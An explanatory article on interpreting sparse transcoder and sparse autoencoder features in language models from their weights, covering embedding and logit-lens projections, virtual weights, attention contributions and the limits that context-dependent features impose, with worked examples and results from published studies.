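# Interpreting sparse transcoder features from model weights alone, and the limits for context-dependent features

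## Transcoders, features and the usual way of explaining them

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer of a language model in a form that people can inspect. MLP layers are one of the two kinds of layer that alternate inside such models. The transcoder divides its computation among thousands of units called features, most of which are inactive at any given moment. Each feature ideally represents a single recognisable pattern, such as Polish surnames. Transcoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the internal computations of neural networks in terms people can understand.

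A trained transcoder comes without labels, so someone has to work out what each feature responds to. The usual method is to run the language model over a large body of text, record where the feature fires, and have a second language model summarise the pattern. Another is to derive the description from the weights, the numbers set during training. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) automated this second method in *Circuit Insights*, with a procedure called WeightLens. WeightLens works well for features that respond to particular words but mostly misses features that depend on earlier text.

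### The parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are all transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (the smallest version of GPT-2 has just over 50,000 of them). An embedding matrix $W_E$ assigns each token a vector, and that vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps that layer $l$ performs at position $t$ as follows:

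$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

The sum in the top line runs over attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to every position up to the current one and copies in a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP layer in the bottom line takes input from the current position only. Any information about earlier words in an MLP layer's input must therefore have come through an attention head in the same layer or an earlier one.

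Each step only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

### Superposition

An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. Explaining the layer by finding out what each neuron stands for rarely works in language models, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city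 names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, studied the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. In one experiment, the network had to embed five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were sparse (each absent from most inputs), the network stored additional features in overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron.

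When features overlap, the presence of one slightly changes the readings of the others, which is called interference. Sparsity limits interference because two overlapping features seldom occur on the same input.

Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish it, and that the sparse methods described next can recover interpretable features even without superposition. Interpretable features are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the units the model uses.

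### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions and not neurons, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a single hidden layer much wider than the vector it receives. It takes the activations $x$ at one point in the model, computes a long list $z$ of feature activations, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

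The function ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1,$$

a standard form that also appears in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), by Ge and colleagues. The squared term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The other term is the sum of the feature activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for sparsity. Some newer versions use a different activation function or a different sparsity penalty, with the same aim.

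A transcoder has the same shape and a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and must produce that layer's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

An SAE reproduces the model's activations at one point, while a transcoder reproduces the MLP layer's computation from input to output.

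Every transcoder feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector $f_{\text{enc}}$ is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and decides when the feature fires. Its decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}$ is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and is what the feature writes into the residual stream. For a single feature with bias $b$ the arithmetic is short:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(f_{\text{enc}} \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{contribution to the output} = z\,f_{\text{dec}}$$

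If the dot product plus the bias is 3, the feature fires at strength 3 and adds three times its decoder vector to the stream. If the total is −1, the feature does not fire and adds nothing. Anything that makes a feature fire must act through that dot product, so the encoder vector is a promising place to look for an explanation.

Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders because SAEs make it hard to trace how one feature affects another across an MLP layer. An SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect has to be recalculated for every input. A transcoder replaces those neurons, and the links between its features and features in other layers are fixed numbers.

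A transcoder only approximates the MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues measured the error by replacing the MLP layer with the transcoder and recording how much worse the model predicted text. On GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs of equal sparsity. The comparison may favor transcoders somewhat, because the learning rate used for both was tuned only on transcoders. Both methods leave some error, so a description of a transcoder feature describes an approximation of the MLP layer.

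A skip transcoder is a variant that adds a direct affine path from input to output alongside the features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) introduced it in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, where they also found transcoder features significantly more interpretable than SAE features trained on the same model and data. Another variant, the cross-layer transcoder, has features that read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built this kind at Anthropic and describe it in *Circuit Tracing*.

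### Descriptions from activations

The standard method for describing a feature in words was first used on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. They collected passages on which a neuron was active, showed them to GPT-4 along with the activation on each token, and asked for a short explanation. They then had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activation on each token from the explanation alone, and scored the explanation by the correlation between predicted and true activations.

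The team produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, reported that over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8 and that the vast majority scored poorly. Polysemantic neurons are hard to explain because a neuron that responds to four unrelated things has no short description.

Later groups moved the procedure to SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a version that has three stages:

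1. Run the model and its SAEs over a sample of 10 million tokens of web text and store every feature's activations.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it fires, mark the activating tokens, and have Llama 3.1 70B write a description.
3. Give the description to a scoring model, which must tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not.

Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million features. More recent systems use stronger models and let them run experiments. In *SAGE*, by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), GPT-5 proposes four rival explanations from the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly. It writes new sentences to test them, checks whether the feature fires, and accepts, rejects or revises each explanation.

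Such a description depends on the corpus. One of the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied has 131,000 features for each layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of a layer's features never fired in the 10 million tokens, and 30% (including those that never fired) fired at most 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 1% and 15%. The choice of text therefore matters most for rare features. For features that fire often enough, they found that the choice of dataset made little difference to the scores.

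The choice of passages also affects the descriptions. Descriptions written from only the strongest activations tend to be concise and specific, but they fail to cover the weaker activations, which are the majority. Sampling across the whole range of strengths covers more cases but can produce descriptions too broad to be useful. The group also acknowledged that 32-token windows are too short to explain features that depend on longer stretches of text.

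The explainer model is another source of doubt. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the pipeline explains one black box with another, and that its results change with the prompt and the explainer's training. Han and colleagues observe that different language models often explain the same feature differently. The objection is weaker for average quality, because in tests by Paulo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly better than Llama 3.1 70B as an explainer, and both came close to a human. But two explainers can have similar average scores and still disagree about a particular feature.

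The vagueness of automatic descriptions is easier to demonstrate. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with automatic descriptions, labels one transcoder feature in the model Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions in "n't". Han and colleagues tested the label with sentences containing "won't" and "don't", and the feature did not fire. It responds to the ending of "can't" and to hardly anything else. The label is a reasonable summary of the texts on which the feature fired, but it wrongly implies that the feature fires on "n't" contractions in general.

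The most serious problem is that highlighted passages show where a feature fires but not what made it fire. Dunefsky and colleagues examined a feature in GPT2-small that fires on semicolons inside citations, where a semicolon separates one author and year from the next. The opening bracket, surname and year distinguish this semicolon from others, but only the semicolon is highlighted, so the explainer model has to infer that the rest matters. OpenAI listed the same limitation for its neuron explanations, which described correlations without the mechanism behind them and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

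Experiments on neurons support this. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), by Huang and colleagues, tested GPT-4's explanations by checking whether each neuron fired on all and only the inputs its explanation described, and by intervening on the neuron to see whether it played the causal role the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no evidence of the implied causal roles. SAE and transcoder features are cleaner than neurons, so these error rates may not apply to them, but they are explained in largely the same way.

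### Two kinds of feature

The semicolon feature is context-dependent, meaning that whether it fires depends on earlier tokens as well as the current one. A semicolon in ordinary prose does not activate it. A context-independent, or token-based, feature fires on particular tokens whatever comes before them. A likely example is in the first MLP layer of GPT2-small. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied its encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, all pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish.

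This difference matters for any method that works from weights. A list of tokens, which can be read directly from the weights, almost fully describes the surname feature. For the semicolon feature, the best possible list contains only the semicolon and omits the context the feature depends on.

### What "from weights alone" permits

The phrase "from weights alone" has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, a description uses only products of matrices and vectors fixed by training, such as the multiplication that produced the list of surname endings, and no text passes through the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret SAE features this way, without a corpus or an explainer model. They later switch features off while running the model on real prompts, to check that the effects match those predicted from the weights, but they don't use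 these runs to produce the interpretations.

The loose sense also permits a few runs of the model on single tokens, as in WeightLens. This method proposes candidate tokens from the weights, feeds each one to the model by itself, and keeps those that activate the feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues added this validation step because a token with a strong connection to a feature in the weights does not always activate it when the model runs. A run includes the nonlinear layers between the embedding and the feature, and the bias that the feature's input has to overcome, both of which a single matrix product leaves out. The step requires no corpus, since the candidates come from the model's vocabulary, but it favours token-based features by construction, because a token on its own has no earlier words.

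In both senses, weight-only methods still depend on data, because the transcoder is trained on activations recorded on a large amount of text. But they don't need a further corpus to describe its features.

### A blind rating of 100 features

How much such methods can explain depends on how many features are context-independent. The transcoder paper gives an early indication. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder on layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the inputs to the same layer's MLP, so that both sets of encoder vectors read from the same place. For each feature, they gathered the passages that activated it most in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They then shuffled all 100 features and judged each without knowing which network it came from.

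| Judgement | Transcoder (50 features) | SAE (50 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable and context-free | 6 | 16 |

The paper's main conclusion was that transcoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features. The bottom row of the table matters most here. Of the 41 transcoder features that made sense to the raters, only 6 (about 15%, against 42% for the SAE) appeared to fire on a single token with no evident pattern in the context. A person could recognise a pattern from examples for nearly all the transcoder features, and most of those patterns involved the surrounding text.

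The sample was small. With 6 features in 50, a standard 95% interval for the true share of context-free features runs from roughly 6% to 24%. The criterion was also narrow, since the raters counted a feature as context-free only if it seemed to fire on a single token. A feature for a whole family of surname endings might not have qualified. All the features came from one layer, well past the middle of one small model. In GPT2-small, the same researchers noticed that features of the first MLP layer tend to respond to single tokens, so rating features from that layer would probably have found many more context-free ones.

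## How a feature's activation divides into fixed weights and changing inputs

Whether a transcoder feature fires depends on the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, this dot product splits into separate contributions from the current token, earlier features and attention heads. Most of these contributions combine fixed weights with values that change with the text, which a method that works from weights alone does not have.

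### The full sum

Consider feature $i'$ of the transcoder in layer $l'$, at token position $t$. Its total before the threshold is its pre-activation, $u$:

$$u = f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} \cdot x_{\text{mid}}^{(l',t)} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}$$

The stream $x_{\text{mid}}$ begins as the embedding $e_t$ of the current token. GPT-2 adds a vector $p_t$ for the token's position. Llama and Gemma models handle position inside their attention heads, so they don't have this term. The model then adds the outputs of every MLP layer before $l'$ and of every attention head up to and including layer $l'$. Pythia models run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so a layer's heads don't feed its own MLP.

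To break up the MLP outputs, Dunefsky and colleagues replace each one with the output of that layer's transcoder, written here feature by feature:

$$\text{MLP}^{(l)}(x) \approx \sum_j z^{(l,j)} f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,j)} + b_{\text{dec}}^{(l)}$$

Write $f$ for the encoder vector of the feature under study and $a^{(l,h)}_t$ for the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ at position $t$. The pre-activation becomes

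$$u \approx f \cdot e_t + f \cdot p_t + \sum_{l<l'} \sum_j z^{(l,j)} \big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,j)} \cdot f\big) + \sum_{l \le l'} \sum_h f \cdot a^{(l,h)}_t + b$$

where $b$ collects all the biases: the feature's own, and the effect of the constant vectors $b_{\text{dec}}^{(l)}$ that earlier transcoders add to the stream.

The activation is then $z = \text{ReLU}(u)$, so when $u$ is negative, the contributions still exist but the activation is zero. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore apply the decomposition to features that are already active, where they can ignore the ReLU.

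Other transcoders keep the same sum and change the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which sets the activation to zero unless the pre-activation exceeds a threshold. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of image models, uses a TopK rule that keeps the 1,024 largest pre-activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Under this rule, a feature with a large positive pre-activation still does not fire if 1,024 other features in the layer have larger ones.

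### Earlier features

The contribution of one earlier feature at the same position is

$$\underbrace{z^{(l,j)}}_{\text{changes with the input}} \; \underbrace{\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,j)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\big)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

The fixed factor is the virtual weight between the two features, which measures how far the earlier feature's decoder vector points in the direction the later feature responds to. The earlier feature pushes the later one towards firing if this weight is positive and away from firing if it is negative. If the decoder vector is at right angles to that direction, the weight is zero and the earlier feature has no direct effect on the later one.

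Once the transcoders are trained, researchers can compute every virtual weight without running the model. Multiplying an earlier layer's decoder matrix by a later feature's encoder vector gives the virtual weights from all of the earlier layer's features to that later feature. In the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Its virtual weight to a later feature is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of its own decoder vectors for layers before the later feature's.

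A virtual weight gives the earlier feature's effect on the later one per unit of activation, but it doesn't show when the earlier feature fires. Two features that never fire on the same token can still have a large virtual weight between them, which is one form of interference weight.

### Attention heads

Each attention head has two parts. Its QK circuit computes an attention score for every source position $s$, and its OV circuit, a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, transforms the residual vector at that position before the head copies it to the current one. The head's output at $t$ is the sum of the transformed vectors, each multiplied by its score. Taking the dot product with the encoder vector gives the contribution of one source position through one head:

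$$\text{score}^{(l,h)}(t, s)\, \Big(\big(W_{OV}^{(l,h)}\big)^{T} f\Big) \cdot x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,s)}$$

This formula uses the identity $f \cdot (W_{OV}\,x) = (W_{OV}^T f) \cdot x$, which moves the matrix from the residual vector to the encoder vector. The new vector $W_{OV}^T f$ is fixed. It is the direction at the source position that this head would turn into input for the feature, and Dunefsky and colleagues treat it as an encoder vector in its own right. Its dot product with an earlier feature's decoder vector,

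$$\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(k,j)}\big)^T \big(W_{OV}^{(l,h)}\big)^T f,$$

is a virtual weight that passes through the attention head. On a real input, this fixed number has two changing multipliers: the earlier feature's activation at the source position and the attention score.

The score depends on the residual vectors at both positions and on the competing scores of every other position the head could attend to. This dependence is the main obstacle to reading the attention term from weights.

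| Contribution | Fixed by training | Changes with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | The dot product of each token's embedding with $f$ | Which token is present |
| Position (in GPT-2) | The dot product of each position vector with $f$ | Which position it is |
| Earlier feature at the same position | The virtual weight | The earlier feature's activation |
| Source position read by an attention head | The vector $W_{OV}^T f$ | The attention score and the source position's residual vector |
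| Biases | Everything | Nothing |

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and the feature under study has the encoder vector $(1, 2)$. An earlier feature has the decoder vector $(0.5, 1)$. The virtual weight between them is

$$(0.5 \times 1) + (1 \times 2) = 2.5$$

On some input, the earlier feature fires with strength 2, so it contributes $2 \times 2.5 = 5$. The current token's embedding is $(1, 0)$, which contributes 1. One attention head gives an earlier word a score of 0.5, and its OV matrix turns that word's residual vector into $(1, 1)$, whose dot product with the encoder vector is 3. Attention therefore contributes $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. The feature's bias is −4, and there is no position term.

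$$u = 5 + 1 + 1.5 - 4 = 3.5$$

The feature's activation is 3.5. Adding up the stream before taking the dot product gives the same answer. The stream is $(1, 0) + 2\,(0.5, 1) + 0.5\,(1, 1) = (2.5, 2.5)$, its dot product with $(1, 2)$ is 7.5, and subtracting 4 leaves 3.5.

Without the attention term, the feature would still fire, at 2, so on this input the earlier word strengthens the feature but isn't necessary. If the bias were −6, the total would be 1.5 with attention and 0 without it, so the feature would fire only when the earlier word was present. The virtual weight would be 2.5 in both cases. With the original bias, if the earlier feature were inactive, the total would be $1 + 1.5 - 4 = -1.5$ and the feature would not fire, even though no weight would have changed.

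### Why sparse autoencoders lack this split

The decomposition depends on replacing each MLP layer with a transcoder. Suppose instead that one SAE feature describes the input to an ordinary MLP layer and another SAE feature describes its output. To measure how the earlier feature affects the later one, a researcher has to go through the MLP's neurons. With $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ for the MLP's two weight matrices, the strength of the connection at input $x$ is

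$$f_{\text{enc}}^{\text{later}} \cdot \big(W_{\text{out}}\, D(x)\, W_{\text{in}}\, f_{\text{dec}}^{\text{earlier}}\big)$$

The diagonal matrix $D(x)$ holds the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function at the current input. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for neurons that are on and 0 for neurons that are off. Suppose two neurons carry the signal between two SAE features, with strengths of +3 and −3. The connection is +3 when only the first neuron is on, −3 when only the second is on, and 0 when both are on. The two features have no single connection strength, because everything else in the stream helps determine which neurons are on.

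Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the practical consequence with a hypothetical feature for Polish surnames that feeds a later SAE feature. An experiment on one sentence might show that the surname feature matters there, but not whether a feature for English surnames could have the same effect, or whether the Polish one would fail to have it in another sentence. Averaging over many sentences gives a general figure, but it no longer describes what happened in any one of them.

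A transcoder is also nonlinear, but each of its features has one nonlinearity, which acts on that feature's own pre-activation. Each feature therefore depends on the input only through one number, its activation, and researchers can check which inputs change that number.

Some readings of SAE weights survive, because they don't have to cross an MLP. Liu and Deng multiply a feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings to find which tokens tend to activate it, and its decoder vector by the unembedding matrix to find which output tokens it promotes. They also project the decoder vector into the attention heads of the next layer, using each head's query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$:

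$$q = \text{Norm}(f_{\text{dec}})\, W_Q, \qquad k = \text{Norm}(f_{\text{dec}})\, W_K$$

The query vector $q$ measures how an active feature changes what its own position attends to, and the key vector $k$ measures how the feature changes the attention its position receives from later positions. These projections are approximations because Liu and Deng normalise the decoder vector by itself, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream.

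SAE features in different layers also have virtual weights along the residual stream, computed the same way as those of transcoder features. These weights describe only the path that bypasses the MLP layers in between. No such path connects features on an MLP layer's input side to an SAE trained on that layer's output, because the SAE's input comes entirely from the MLP.

### What the formula leaves out

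The models that Dunefsky and colleagues studied apply LayerNorm before each MLP layer. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Because this happens before the encoder vector is applied, it multiplies every contribution except the feature's own bias by the same factor. If that factor were 0.5 in the worked example, the contributions would total 3.75 instead of 7.5, and with a bias of −4 the feature would not activate. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the factor as a constant and estimate it by comparing the vector's length before and after normalisation.

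This does little harm to the ranking of virtual weights. At any one position, the same factor multiplies the contributions of all earlier features to the feature under study, so their order stays the same. The factor can still affect whether the feature fires, because it does not apply to the feature's bias. Contributions through attention are multiplied by a further factor, because the model also normalises the stream at the source position before the head uses it.

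The transcoders' reconstruction error is harder to dismiss. At each earlier layer, the real MLP output equals the transcoder's output plus an error vector, so the sum must include the dot product of that error with the encoder vector. The error changes with the input, no feature accounts for it, and it can build up over several layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly demanding, chosen because the original model completed them correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure is also for whole predictions, and the error in a single feature's sum could be much smaller or larger.

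Turner and colleagues removed one of these problems in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) by training a one-layer transformer without normalisation. In that model, each route between tokens, positions, features and outputs is a fixed product of matrices, and the decomposition is exact apart from the transcoder's error. Writing out all the routes increased the number of weights from 2.9 million to about 331 million.

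Even in this simple model, looking at a single term can be misleading. One feature fires strongly only on newlines and weakly on certain other whitespace tokens, but a reader who saw only its direct weights from tokens and positions would probably conclude that it detects position. The largest positive weights come from positions, while the newline token has only a weak positive weight and those other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative ones. Position also affects the feature through attention, and Turner and colleagues found that the direct and attention contributions add up to a roughly constant amount. Position therefore acts like a bias on this feature and does little to determine when it fires.

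A virtual weight also omits indirect influence, in which one feature activates a second and the second activates a third. The full sum includes this influence as part of the second feature's activation, so the first feature's term understates its importance. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues studied a feature in GPT2-small that fires on semicolons inside citations. They found that two semicolon features in the first layer's transcoder contributed to this citation feature directly. The same two features also had some of the strongest virtual weights to a middle-layer feature, which in turn contributed to the citation feature.

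To follow such chains, Dunefsky and colleagues apply the decomposition repeatedly, working back from the target feature towards the embeddings. At each step, they keep only the earlier features that contribute most on a given input and treat each of these as a new target. The virtual weights along each path are fixed, but the choice of path depends on the activations and attention scores from running the model on that input.

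### The Jacobian version

Ameisen and colleagues handle normalisation, error and attention together by working on one prompt at a time. They run the model on the prompt, record its attention scores and normalisation factors, and hold these at their recorded values. With these frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another's pre-activation is linear. For ordinary per-layer transcoders, as Golimblevskaia and colleagues adapt the method, the contribution of an earlier feature is

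$$z^{(l,j)} \big(f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\big)^T J\, f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,j)}$$

The matrix $J$ is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the stream at the later feature changes when one coordinate of the stream at the earlier feature changes slightly. The calculation also holds the MLP layers' outputs constant, so influence through intermediate features appears as separate links.

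$J$ is a sum over all the routes a vector can take between the two features through the residual stream and attention heads. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through a head multiplies it by $W_{OV}$ and the recorded attention score. If the only route is the residual stream and there is no normalisation, $J$ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the activation times the ordinary virtual weight.

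A single attention head can make the connection between two features depend on the prompt. Suppose that a head between the two features in the worked example attends from the current position to itself, and that its OV matrix turns the decoder vector $(0.5, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$, whose dot product with the encoder vector is 1. If the attention score is 0.5, the connection strength becomes $2.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 3$. On another prompt, where the score is 0.1, it is 2.6. The method is no longer weight-only, because calculating the connection strength requires the attention score for each prompt.

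Attention heads also no longer have their own term in the sum, because the links between features already include their effect. Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder errors as extra sources, called error nodes, which have no inputs. The contributions to each feature then sum exactly to its pre-activation on that prompt. The resulting diagram of sources and links is called an attribution graph. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, write that their team studied such graphs mainly to avoid interference weights.

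Freezing the attention scores leaves out the reason a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In their graph, the word "National" has very little influence on the answer. They suspect that it mainly directs attention to the right words, which the method does not measure because it takes the attention scores as given.

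## Reading tokens off a feature's encoder and decoder vectors

The current token's direct contribution to a feature's pre-activation depends only on fixed weights, so anyone with those weights can compute it for every token in the vocabulary and see which tokens do the most to activate the feature. A similar calculation with the decoder vector shows which output tokens the feature makes more likely.

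### Which tokens switch a feature on

The first calculation is the embedding projection, which Dunefsky and colleagues call the de-embedding:

$$W_E^T f_{\text{enc}}$$

The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column per token, so the result is a list with one score per token. To describe the feature, a researcher sorts the list and looks for a pattern among the highest-scoring tokens.

Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the list headed by *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski* and inferred that their GPT2-small feature generally fires on Polish surnames. This label is a human judgement about a list computed from the weights. The ending *-chenko* is typically Ukrainian and *-oglu* Turkish, so a broader label would fit these five tokens at least as well. Choosing between the labels would require reading further down the list or running the model on some names.

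This feature is a favourable case because it is in the first layer, and at that point the residual stream contains only the token's embedding, a position vector and the output of one layer of attention heads.

### Which tokens a feature promotes

The unembedding projection applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the decoder vector alone:

$$W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(f_{\text{dec}})$$

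The result is one score per output token. A positive score means the feature raises the token's logit when it fires, and a negative score means the feature lowers it. Researchers also call this method the logit lens.

The scores are approximate because the decoder vector is normalised by itself. They also cover only the direct path from the feature to the output, and leave out anything later layers do with what the feature wrote.

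Bloom and Lin (2024) applied the logit lens to SAE features in an early informal post, *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*. They described the distribution of each feature's token scores by its standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. If the distribution has a long right tail, for example, a few tokens score far above the rest, and the feature may be promoting those tokens in particular.

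### Why the two readings can disagree

A feature resembles a rule whose condition and result need not involve the same words.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and uses the same vector for a token at the input and at the output. A feature has the encoder vector $(1, 2)$ and the decoder vector $(2, -1)$. Leaving out normalisation, the scores for three tokens are:

| Token | Token vector | Embedding projection | Unembedding projection |
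|---|---|---|---|
| election | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| year | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 |
| fish | (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 |

The word "election" pushes the feature towards firing, and the feature then promotes "year". Either list alone would give half of the rule.

The example imitates a real feature that the blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes, from an SAE on Gemma-2 2B's layer-19 MLP. The inputs that activate it most include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and its top output tokens are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". It seems to fire on events and promote words that complete phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day".

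The post accompanies a paper by Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, which gives an idea of how common such cases are. For each of 100 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, they compared a description based on activating text with one based on output tokens. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output tokens pointed to a more general concept than the activating text. For another 23, the descriptions covered different but related aspects, such as events and time words. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

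These figures probably overstate how often the descriptions agree, because the group considered only descriptions that had passed tests of both the feature's triggers and its effects. The comparison also used activating text rather than the embedding projection for the input side, so it doesn't measure how often the two projections agree.

### Adding output tokens to activation-based descriptions

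If activating passages and output tokens carry different information, a description based on both should be better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this on thousands of features from several models. They had GPT-4o mini describe each feature from the passages that activated it, from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in its unembedding projection, or from both. Using only the output tokens requires no corpus, but it still requires a second language model to turn the tokens into a sentence.

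Each description then faced two tests:

- **Input test.** Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation, counting only the strongest token in each sentence.
- **Output test.** The researchers forced the feature to fire strongly while the model wrote text, and did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick out the text that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

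The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, for three of the sets of SAE features.

| Features | Test | Passages only | Output tokens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | Input | 56.6 | 50.1 | 66.9 |
| | Output | 49.2 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | Input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 62.1 |
| | Output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT2-small, MLP | Input | 39.7 | 6.3 | 51.2 |
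| | Output | 34.0 | 38.3 | 38.1 |

Adding output tokens to the passages raised the input score by about 6 to 12 points. This is surprising because they come from the decoder vector, which doesn't affect whether the feature fires. Part of the gain may come from how the test is scored. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative description makes the sentence writer more likely to include at least one token that activates the feature. One such token is enough to raise a sentence's score, so a description could do better on this test without becoming more precise.

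The output scores are less consistent. Descriptions based on output tokens scored higher than those based on passages for the Gemma features, but not for the Llama features, and on GPT2-small every version scored close to chance. The group got better results from a third source of evidence, the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is forced to fire on random prompts. On the Llama features, joining the finished descriptions from all three sources raised the output score to 55.5%.

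The MLP rows are the most relevant to transcoders, whose decoder vectors also write an MLP layer's output. In those rows, output tokens alone usually failed to identify what activates a feature, passing the input test for only 20.2% of the Llama features and 6.3% of the GPT2-small features.

The unembedding projection can help even when no text in a corpus activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia classed as dead because no text in its sample had activated them. For each feature, they tried about 1,600 prompts built from the feature's output tokens and from descriptions based on those tokens. They activated 62% of the residual-stream features with at least one prompt, but only 9.1% of the MLP features. In most successful cases, the prompt was just a beginning-of-text marker and one token. Because they tried so many prompts per feature, a success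 doesn't mean that the top token was a good guess.

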